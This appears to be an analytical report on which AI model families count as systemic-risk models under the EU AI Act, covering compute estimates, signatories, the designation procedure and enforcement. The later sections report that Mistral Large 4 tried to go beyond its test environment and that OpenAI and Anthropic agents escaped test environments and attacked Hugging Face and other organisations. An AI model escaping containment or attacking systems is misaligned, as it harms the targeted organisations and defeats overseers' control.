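### The four families

Pre-training normally fixes the number of parameters, so models of different sizes usually come from separate runs. Distillation makes this less clear, and the European Commission lists it among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. But the Commission's rules for counting compute allow a parent model and the model trained on its outputs to be different models. A smaller model with its own large pre-training run is therefore probably a separate model, even if it learned from a larger one.

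Epoch AI has estimates for some of the test cases' siblings:

| Sibling | Test case in the same family | Estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral Large | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Not on the list | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not on the list | Unknown |

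Epoch AI does not count releases separately if they build on a model already on its list. Its separate entries for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o therefore suggest, but don't prove, that it considers them separately trained.

**Claude 3.** Anthropic sold Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as three sizes, which suggests three pre-training runs and therefore three legal models. Opus is probably above the threshold, while Sonnet and Haiku, as smaller models of the same generation, may well be below it. Epoch AI's list includes neither of the smaller models, but this is only weak evidence that they are below the threshold, because Anthropic was not among the seven large developers whose releases Epoch AI searched exhaustively. The sizes alone are not enough to determine how much training data each model used or whether the models shared any training. If Anthropic had derived Sonnet from Opus's run, for example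 by removing some of Opus's parameters, Sonnet would be a version of Opus and share its classification.

**Gemini 1.5.** Google described Flash as a smaller model distilled from Pro. Flash is therefore probably a separate model, and Pro's training compute does not count toward its total. Google was among the developers whose releases Epoch AI searched exhaustively, so Flash's absence from the list is somewhat better evidence that it is below the threshold. The name "Gemini 1.5" may therefore cover one model above the threshold, Pro, and one below it, Flash.

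Gemini 1.5 Pro had at least two versions, and the later one scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The two are legally one model if Google made the later version by training the original further, but they are separate models, despite the shared name, if it started again with a new pre-training run. The scores don't show which method Google used, because either could have produced the improvement.

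**GPT-4.** Epoch AI estimated GPT-4 Turbo's training compute from benchmark scores and GPT-4's by a different method, so their nearly identical estimates are not evidence of a shared training run. OpenAI presented GPT-4o as a new model trained on text, images and audio together, which suggests that it had its own training run.

All three are probably above the threshold. If the estimates were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark method, GPT-4 Turbo would be almost exactly at the threshold, but GPT-4o would still be at 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o1 family, by contrast, has versions on both sides of the threshold if Epoch AI is right. Epoch AI lists o1 among the models above 10^25 FLOP and thinks o1-mini is probably below because it is so small.

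The relationship between versions matters most for Mistral Large, because the original is a borderline case and its successor is not. If Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 from scratch, the two are separate models and the successor's compute doesn't count toward the original's. If Mistral instead continued training the original, both are versions of one model with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts Mistral Large above the threshold.

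Separate training runs are more likely. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, further training would have had to use about 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as training the original model. A company that uses that much compute usually has good reason to start again with a better design. But only Mistral's records could confirm that the runs were separate.

### When another company modifies a model

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

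The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. If it were fixed, a company could reach it by fine-tuning a large model on very little data.

A company may not know the original's training compute and may be unable to estimate it. In that case it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
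- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose AI model

Suppose a company fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The limit is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training this model on one token takes about 6 × 405 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the company would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion tokens. Training on 100 billion tokens, a large amount for fine-tuning, would take only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6% of the original compute, so the company would not become a provider under this rule.

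If Meta had published nothing and the company could not make an estimate, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that limit would still take 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 97 days at 40% utilisation. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion but expects the number to grow.

The fallback limit is hard to apply to a borderline model such as Mistral Large. A company that cannot tell whether the original is a systemic-risk model does not know which of the two fallback limits applies, and one is a hundred times the other. It could instead use an outside estimate of the training compute. A third of Epoch AI's figure for Mistral Large is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the higher limit.

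A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It has to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties, because the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The company's documentation has to cover only the modification and the new training data.

Fine-tuning through an API is less clear-cut, because the original provider keeps the model's parameters on its own servers. The Commission says control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4 through OpenAI's API may not count as the modifier.

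Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which institutions materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of its original training compute. This is plausible, since a little fine-tuning on synthetic data can make a small model much better at mathematics.

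In principle, the Commission could still find a significant change in such a case, because the one-third limit is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents the limit as the test for those circumstances. It justifies the high limit as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. As a result, a company that makes a small but dangerous modification, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, will usually not have a provider's duties.

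### New releases with an old deadline

The European Commission applies the transition period for models released before 2 August 2025 to a model's entire lifecycle. It acknowledges that a version released today can therefore qualify for the transition period if it comes from an older model's pre-training run. If Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro further and released the result in December 2026, Google would still have until August 2027 to comply, even if the new version were far more capable.

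A release date alone therefore cannot show whether a provider is late. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, of the training-content summaries that providers have to publish. The list counts the summary for Claude Opus 4.1 as missing. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 a few days after the cut-off date and Claude Opus 4 a few months before it. If Opus 4.1 is a further development of Opus 4, as its name suggests, Anthropic does not have to publish the summary until August 2027.

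Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece, similarly criticises OpenAI for not publishing a proper summary for the GPT-5 family, released on 7 August 2025. This criticism assumes GPT-5 did not come from the same pre-training run as an earlier OpenAI release.

Other companies do not seem to get the same benefit. The law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes an old model after the cut-off date should follow the rules for its modified version, although it expects questions about how this will work in practice. Google could therefore have more time to comply for a heavily modified version of its own old model than a competitor making a similar modification. This advantage is hard to justify in terms of risk, but it will disappear in August 2027.

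Counting several versions as one model also requires the provider to keep using an earlier training run, but OpenAI has declared several recent models to be new. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both state that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. OpenAI says the same of GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 appear to be separate models under the Act even though both belong to the GPT-5 series.

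### The dispute over Sol and Luna

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI published a training summary for Luna, but the AI Accountability Lab found none for Sol or Terra (*GPT-5.6 Luna*, 2026).

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is its base model. But it argues that both present systemic risks because they are large, technologically advanced and at the frontier. It therefore intends to treat such models as separate in its future assessments, each with its own summary.

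The conclusion does not follow, because two versions of one model can both present systemic risks. The Lab also suggests that Sol would need its own summary if it differed significantly from Luna, but the Commission tests for significant change only when a company modifies another company's model. The Lab's assessments have no legal effect.

The Lab's complaint about vague summaries is stronger. It criticises Google for covering whole model families with a single document, even when Google trained the models in significantly different ways. Copyright holders then can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often reveal important differences. Providers can therefore give more detail than the single-run rule may require.

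The public evidence does not show whether Sol and Luna share a pre-training run. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that Sol costs five times as much per token as Luna. This price difference suggests that Sol is a larger model from a separate run, but OpenAI has not disclosed their parameter counts or architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes both models' training data in a single passage, but the description is general enough to fit most of the company's models.

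Sol might also be a later version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which could explain why Sol has no summary of its own, but the document does not name Sol. If Sol had its own pre-training run, it is a separate model and OpenAI must publish a summary for it. The AI Office can find out whether it did by requesting OpenAI's technical documentation.

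## Which current model families are treated as systemic-risk models

According to the European Commission's help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and discussed with them how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The page doesn't name any providers or models. Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but as of late October 2026 no list appears to be public.

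Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- A provider's statement that it notified the Commission, or that its model is a systemic-risk model, would nearly settle the matter. No company seems to have made such a statement about a named current model.
- A model report under the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter would be almost as good, because signatories write these reports only for systemic-risk models. But the reports go to the AI Office, and the chapter requires companies to publish at most a summary. A company's general safety framework proves much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had one before the Code existed.
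- A compute estimate well above 10^25 FLOP is good evidence that the presumption applies.
- High capability without a compute figure is weaker evidence, unless the model is so good that it clearly belongs among the most advanced.

### What a signature proves

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi are not on the list.

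A company's signature is a promise about how it will comply and does not refer to any particular model. Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its image generators, signed all three chapters, although Epoch AI has identified no image model that it believes reached 10^25 FLOP. Pleias, a French developer of small language models, also signed all three. For companies like these, the Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect until they have a systemic-risk model.

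Companies also have reasons to sign the code of practice that are unrelated to their models' status. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported, when the Commission published the first names, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A missing signature also proves little, because the Code is voluntary. The European Commission writes, without naming the exceptions, that "most of the relevant providers" have signed. This implies that at least one company with a systemic-risk model has not.

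The list also changes. In February, the compliance newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories. Meta was already absent, and xAI had signed up to only one chapter. By September the number had fallen to 22, including xAI. Accexible, which the European Commission still listed in April, was among those no longer listed, and the page gives no reason.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

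The introduction to the Safety and Security chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents* page, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, whose providers have the extra duties. Independent experts drafted the chapter and could not decide the status of any model, so this classification is informal. But they knew the rules well and worked closely with the AI Office, which makes their examples close to an official answer and worth more than those on most outside lists.

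Epoch AI calls its judgements about the training compute of all three models "speculative". It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, mainly because Opus 4 is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The bottom of that range is still five times the threshold.

Epoch AI gives no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro because it does not trust benchmark scores to indicate the training compute of reasoning models. It argues instead that Google probably built Gemini 2.5 Pro on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that Google had enough hardware for a training run of this size. The hardware is the better reason, since the first is shaky given that Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is also uncertain.

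Epoch AI's list includes no model from 2026, and there appears to be no independent compute estimate for any closed frontier model released this year. The case that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeds the threshold is therefore based on its capability and on older models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Astra would be below the threshold only if OpenAI had set the capability record of September 2026 with less than a sixth of that compute. More efficient training makes this possible, but OpenAI has far more hardware than before and little reason to use so little of it.

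Astra would also meet the definition of high-impact capabilities without a compute figure, because it holds the record. Similar reasoning applies to Anthropic's and Google's current flagships, which compete directly with Astra and succeeded models that were probably already above the threshold.

The smaller models in these families may not count as systemic-risk models. *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, a French comparison of several models in Journal du Net, lists GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of Astra's price per token. Luna scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, and Astra scores 53. The price gap suggests that Luna is a far smaller model, and it may well be below the threshold. The systemic-risk label could therefore apply to Astra but not to Luna, even though both are GPT-6 models.

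Google may also have systemic-risk models outside the Gemini family. Video generators can be general-purpose models too, and Epoch AI lists Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP. It compared Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and found that users preferred Veo 2's videos. This is weak evidence, because better data or methods could also explain the preference.

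### xAI and Meta

xAI's partial signature is more informative than a full one. The company called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It nevertheless signed the one chapter that matters only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that disliked the rules this much would have had little reason to do so unless it expected to have such a model.

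The compute evidence supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 46 times the threshold and the highest figure on its list. It rates this estimate "high-precision", a rating it gives to none of its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Newer models such as Grok 4.7 have no comparable figure, but xAI would have had to use about 98% less training compute than it did for Grok 3 to bring one of them below the threshold.

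Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Its refusal does not change the status of Llama 3.1 405B. The evidence of compute above 10^25 FLOP is better for that model than for any model from the companies that signed the whole Code, because Meta published the number of parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI also made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it. If Meta never supplies Behemoth to anyone, the model is not on the EU market.

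Informal lists also tend to omit Nvidia. Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and the company is not among the signatories either.

### How Mistral classifies its own models

Mistral publishes a legal page for each of its model families, with a column headed "Classification". Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* lists Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model". Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* gives the same label to Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5. Mistral probably does not consider these models systemic-risk models, since this column would be the natural place to say so. The label does not rule it out, however, because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose AI model.

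The public figures don't show whether that view is correct. Mistral AI trained Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have needed about 98 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is an ordinary length for a large training run, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

Despite its name, Medium 3.5 may be close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Mistral AI* (2026), a directory entry by the software vendor Beam AI, gives it 128 billion parameters. If it uses all of them on every token, it passes the threshold after about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral lists Medium 3.5 as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released in May 2025. If the two share a pre-training run, their compute is counted together, and Mistral has until August 2027 to comply.

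Mistral AI's overview page, *Models*, lists Large 1.0, 2.0, 3 and 4 as separate families, each followed by "and subsequent versions". This wording resembles the Commission's single-run rule and supports the view that Mistral trained Large 2 separately from the original Mistral Large.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters for download on 29 October. Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies the model under the AI Act, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes. Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4*, gives the price, licence and length of text the model can process, but no compute figure or token count.

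Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token it uses 4 of its 128 specialised sub-networks plus one that is always active. At launch Mistral gave 49 billion active parameters, while the later model card gives about 52 billion. With the usual approximation of 6 operations per active parameter per token, the threshold works out as follows:

- with 49 billion active parameters: 10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens
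- with 52 billion active parameters: 10^25 / (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

That is about twice the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It would be a lot of text, but not implausible for a flagship model two years later.

The hardware makes it more likely that Large 4 passed the threshold. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Journal du Net. If each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 31 days at 40% utilisation, or 61 days at 20%, the bottom of the usual range. Since the largest training runs usually take two to four months, Large 4 probably passed the threshold or came very close to it.

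The two calculations do not fully agree. Two months at 40% utilisation would give 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for about 63 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used. Mistral may have finished sooner or achieved lower utilisation. It may also have used much of the cluster's time for training after pre-training, which counts toward the total. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Mistral described this later training as "still in flight" at the launch, so the total was still growing. Large 4 is more likely than not above the threshold, but a short or inefficient run could have kept it below.

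Capability alone would not put Large 4 in the systemic-risk category. It scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-6 Luna and 15 points below Astra. Mistral's best evidence for the model's strength is in cybersecurity, where Large 4 scored 82% on a test of complete cyberattack tasks. Mistral calls this the highest result of any model. But Astra scored 0% on that test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and both had declined some of the tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is most capable. Both scored higher than Large 4 on the other two tests in the same cybersecurity index.

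The model could still pose serious risks. Mistral concedes that it could make real attacks easier, and planned to let security experts and public authorities test a less restricted version before the release. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that Mistral had prevented this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. He gave no details, so it is hard to tell how serious the attempt was.

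Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. Refusals are a safety measure, so they would not help rebut a systemic-risk classification. They are also less reassuring in a downloadable model, since users can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

Publishing the parameters may not relieve Mistral of its other duties, even if Large 4 is below the threshold. The Act's relief applies only to free and open-source licences, and Mistral's may not qualify. It allows commercial use and further training, but a company that wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.

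### Chinese and other open-weight models

Large 4 is one of many capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders know their parameter counts, so they need only the number of training tokens to make a rough compute estimate. The table below takes parameter counts and index scores from Tom's Hardware and adds the number of tokens at which each model would reach 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out private synthetic data and other additions to the total.

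| Model | Developer | Index score | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | 42 billion | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 45 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 42 | 18 billion | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | 16 billion | 104 trillion |
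| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 38 | 49 to 52 billion | 32 to 34 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |

Kimi K3 is the most likely of the Chinese models to be above the threshold. It would reach the threshold with about as many training tokens as Meta used in 2024, and it would be surprising if Moonshot had used fewer for such a large model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are in a similar position to Mistral Large 4, but they have no public chip count to help with the estimate.

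GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are probably below the threshold, since reaching it would take around 100 trillion tokens of useful text, which few developers are likely to have. Both score higher than Mistral Large 4, so if Large 4 is above the threshold, the presumption probably covers it but not two stronger models. The Commission could designate the stronger models, but none of the models in the table matches Astra's 53 points.

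Older estimates add some support for placing Zhipu above the threshold. Epoch AI puts its GLM-4, from January 2024, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with high precision, and its successor GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 with low precision. The list also includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, but no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Xiaomi. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B came close, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor with 27% more compute would have passed the threshold, so Alibaba's newer flagships could easily be above it, but this is a guess based on one older model.

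A Chinese developer has duties under the Act only if it places its model on the EU market, but offering a free download can be enough. The European developer Mistral has offered Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its customers since August 2026, according to Cybernews, so Zhipu would find it hard to argue that the model is unavailable in the EU.

Chinese developers' silence about systemic risk is weak evidence about their models. The AI Accountability Lab found only one Chinese company, MiniMax, that had published the training summary required of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Companies that ignore this requirement are unlikely to announce that they also have the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

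### The evidence for each family

The confidence ratings below are judgements about whether a model falls under Article 51(1)(a). They assume that the provider has placed the model on the EU market and that the Commission has not accepted a rebuttal. A "low" rating means that there is little evidence for including the model, not that the model is probably below the threshold.

| Provider and model | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Main evidence | Confidence |
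|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Capability record in September 2026; GPT-4.5 already at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | High |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Claude Opus 4 already at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP; drafters of the chapter named that model | High |
| Google, current Gemini flagship | Yes | Drafters named Gemini 2.5 Pro; very large computing resources | High |
| xAI, Grok 3 and later flagships | Yes, and only this chapter | Grok 3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with high precision | High |
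| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | No | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from figures that Meta published | High |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Yes | 3,800 chips; above the threshold with more than 32 to 34 trillion tokens | Medium |
| Mistral, Large 3 and Medium 3.5 | Yes | Compute could be on either side; Mistral's label does not mention systemic risk | Low |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | No | Above the threshold with more than 16 trillion tokens | Medium to high |
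| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | No | Above the threshold with more than 42 trillion tokens; two older models probably above it | Medium |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | No | Highest index score among the open-weight models compared; token count needed is 40 trillion | Low to medium |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No | Above the threshold with more than 34 trillion tokens; lowest index score of the group | Low to medium |
| Alibaba, current Qwen flagship | No | An older model reached 79% of the threshold | Low |

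## What official classification would change

An official classification would replace estimates and confidence ratings with a legal answer for each model. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, which ends with a published list of systemic-risk models.

### No list so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published a list of systemic-risk models or designated any model. Its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives providers an email address for notifications, but contained no list in May 2026. Its 25 November news item, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, covers the AI Office's early enforcement work and mentions no designation. The Commission could still have made a decision without announcing it.

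The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives no date by which the first list must appear. The Commission must also protect intellectual property and trade secrets when it publishes the list. This could be difficult because notifications often arrive months before release, so a list updated after each one would reveal models that companies had not yet announced. The Commission could avoid this by adding each model only when it reaches the market.

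### The procedure step by step

*CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, includes all six paragraphs of Article 52 and the recitals that explain them. Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that a model it is planning will use more than 10^25 FLOP.

1. **Notification.** The company has until 15 March to notify the Commission and must include the information that shows the condition is or will be met. If it stays silent and the Commission finds out, the Commission may designate the model. Recital 112 considers early notice especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.
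2. **Rebuttal.** The company may attach arguments against classification, which must be "sufficiently substantiated".
3. **Decision.** Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Suppose the model passes the threshold on 1 May and the Commission decides on 1 September. If it accepts the rebuttal, the company had the extra duties for four months and is now free of them. If it rejects the rebuttal, the duties simply continue. A company that ignored them over the summer would have broken the rules in both cases.
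4. **Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria, with or without an alert from the scientific panel. The panel's 60 experts took office only in June 2026, so it could not have sent an alert during the first ten months of the rules.
5. **Reassessment.** The provider of a model designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. It needs objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so it cannot simply repeat its old arguments. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.
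6. **Publication.** The Commission must publish the list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

A model's position relative to others can change in six months. At its recent pace, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by about seven points in that time, as much as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The provider of a designated model could therefore reasonably cite newer, stronger models as a reason for reassessment.

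Article 52 lets the provider of a model designated by the Commission request a reassessment, but it gives no such right to the provider of a model that entered the category automatically. That model may fall behind the most advanced models just as quickly, yet the article lets its provider contest the classification only when notifying the Commission. This is hard to justify, because a model classified by presumption has usually had less individual scrutiny than a designated one.

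The gap matters less for the four test cases because their providers have until August 2027 to notify the Commission. Any provider that has not yet notified it can still attach a rebuttal based on how far its model has fallen behind.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission says it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

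The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if these are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. These channels could help the AI Office find models that providers have failed to notify it about, since employees know much more about training compute than outsiders do.

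The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's note published on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August. That must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week.

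The sources also disagree about how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq say that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, in addition to the requests about safety. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa, gives "more than 30" as the total number of companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. These figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" was probably the total.

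In the safety requests, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. By then the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The scientific panel added questions to these requests after a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission asked both companies about every containment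 breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

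*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in this case, partly because it has exemptions for research and the attacks happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this, because it also covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's case would be strongest for models already on the EU market when the attacks happened.

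### What the requests reveal about classification

Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a provisional view of which companies provide such models, even though it has published no list. It may have based that view on notifications, its own assessments or both.

A request for information does not classify a model, however. According to Mondaq, the Commission can use Article 91 requests to check compliance with both the duties of all general-purpose providers and the extra duties for systemic-risk models. A company asked about the extra duties could still reply that none of its models is in the systemic-risk category. The copyright requests are even weaker evidence of classification, because every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

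A company that received no safety request may still have a systemic-risk model. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers, so it did not send requests to all of them. Her figure of about 10 companies is therefore not a count of all providers with systemic-risk models.

According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so OpenAI probably accepts that at least one of its models is in that category, though it may have reported the attack as a precaution.

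The requests sent to companies do not settle the status of GPT-4 or the other three test cases, because the public accounts of those requests do not name the models concerned. OpenAI has had much newer models on the market since the duties began to apply, and the questions are more likely to be about those than about a model from 2023.

### The review of the threshold

The Commission's May 2026 page describes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as "currently under review". It does not indicate whether the Commission wants to raise or lower the threshold, or when the review will end. The Joint Research Centre began the technical groundwork in September 2024, when it assembled an international group of experts. Joint Research Centre (2025) lists six reports from this work, including the one in which Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

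The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If either objects, the change does not take effect.

The table applies three possible thresholds to Epoch AI's central estimates. The last column gives a selection of other models, not a full count.

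| Threshold | Test cases above it | Other models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large | Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 |

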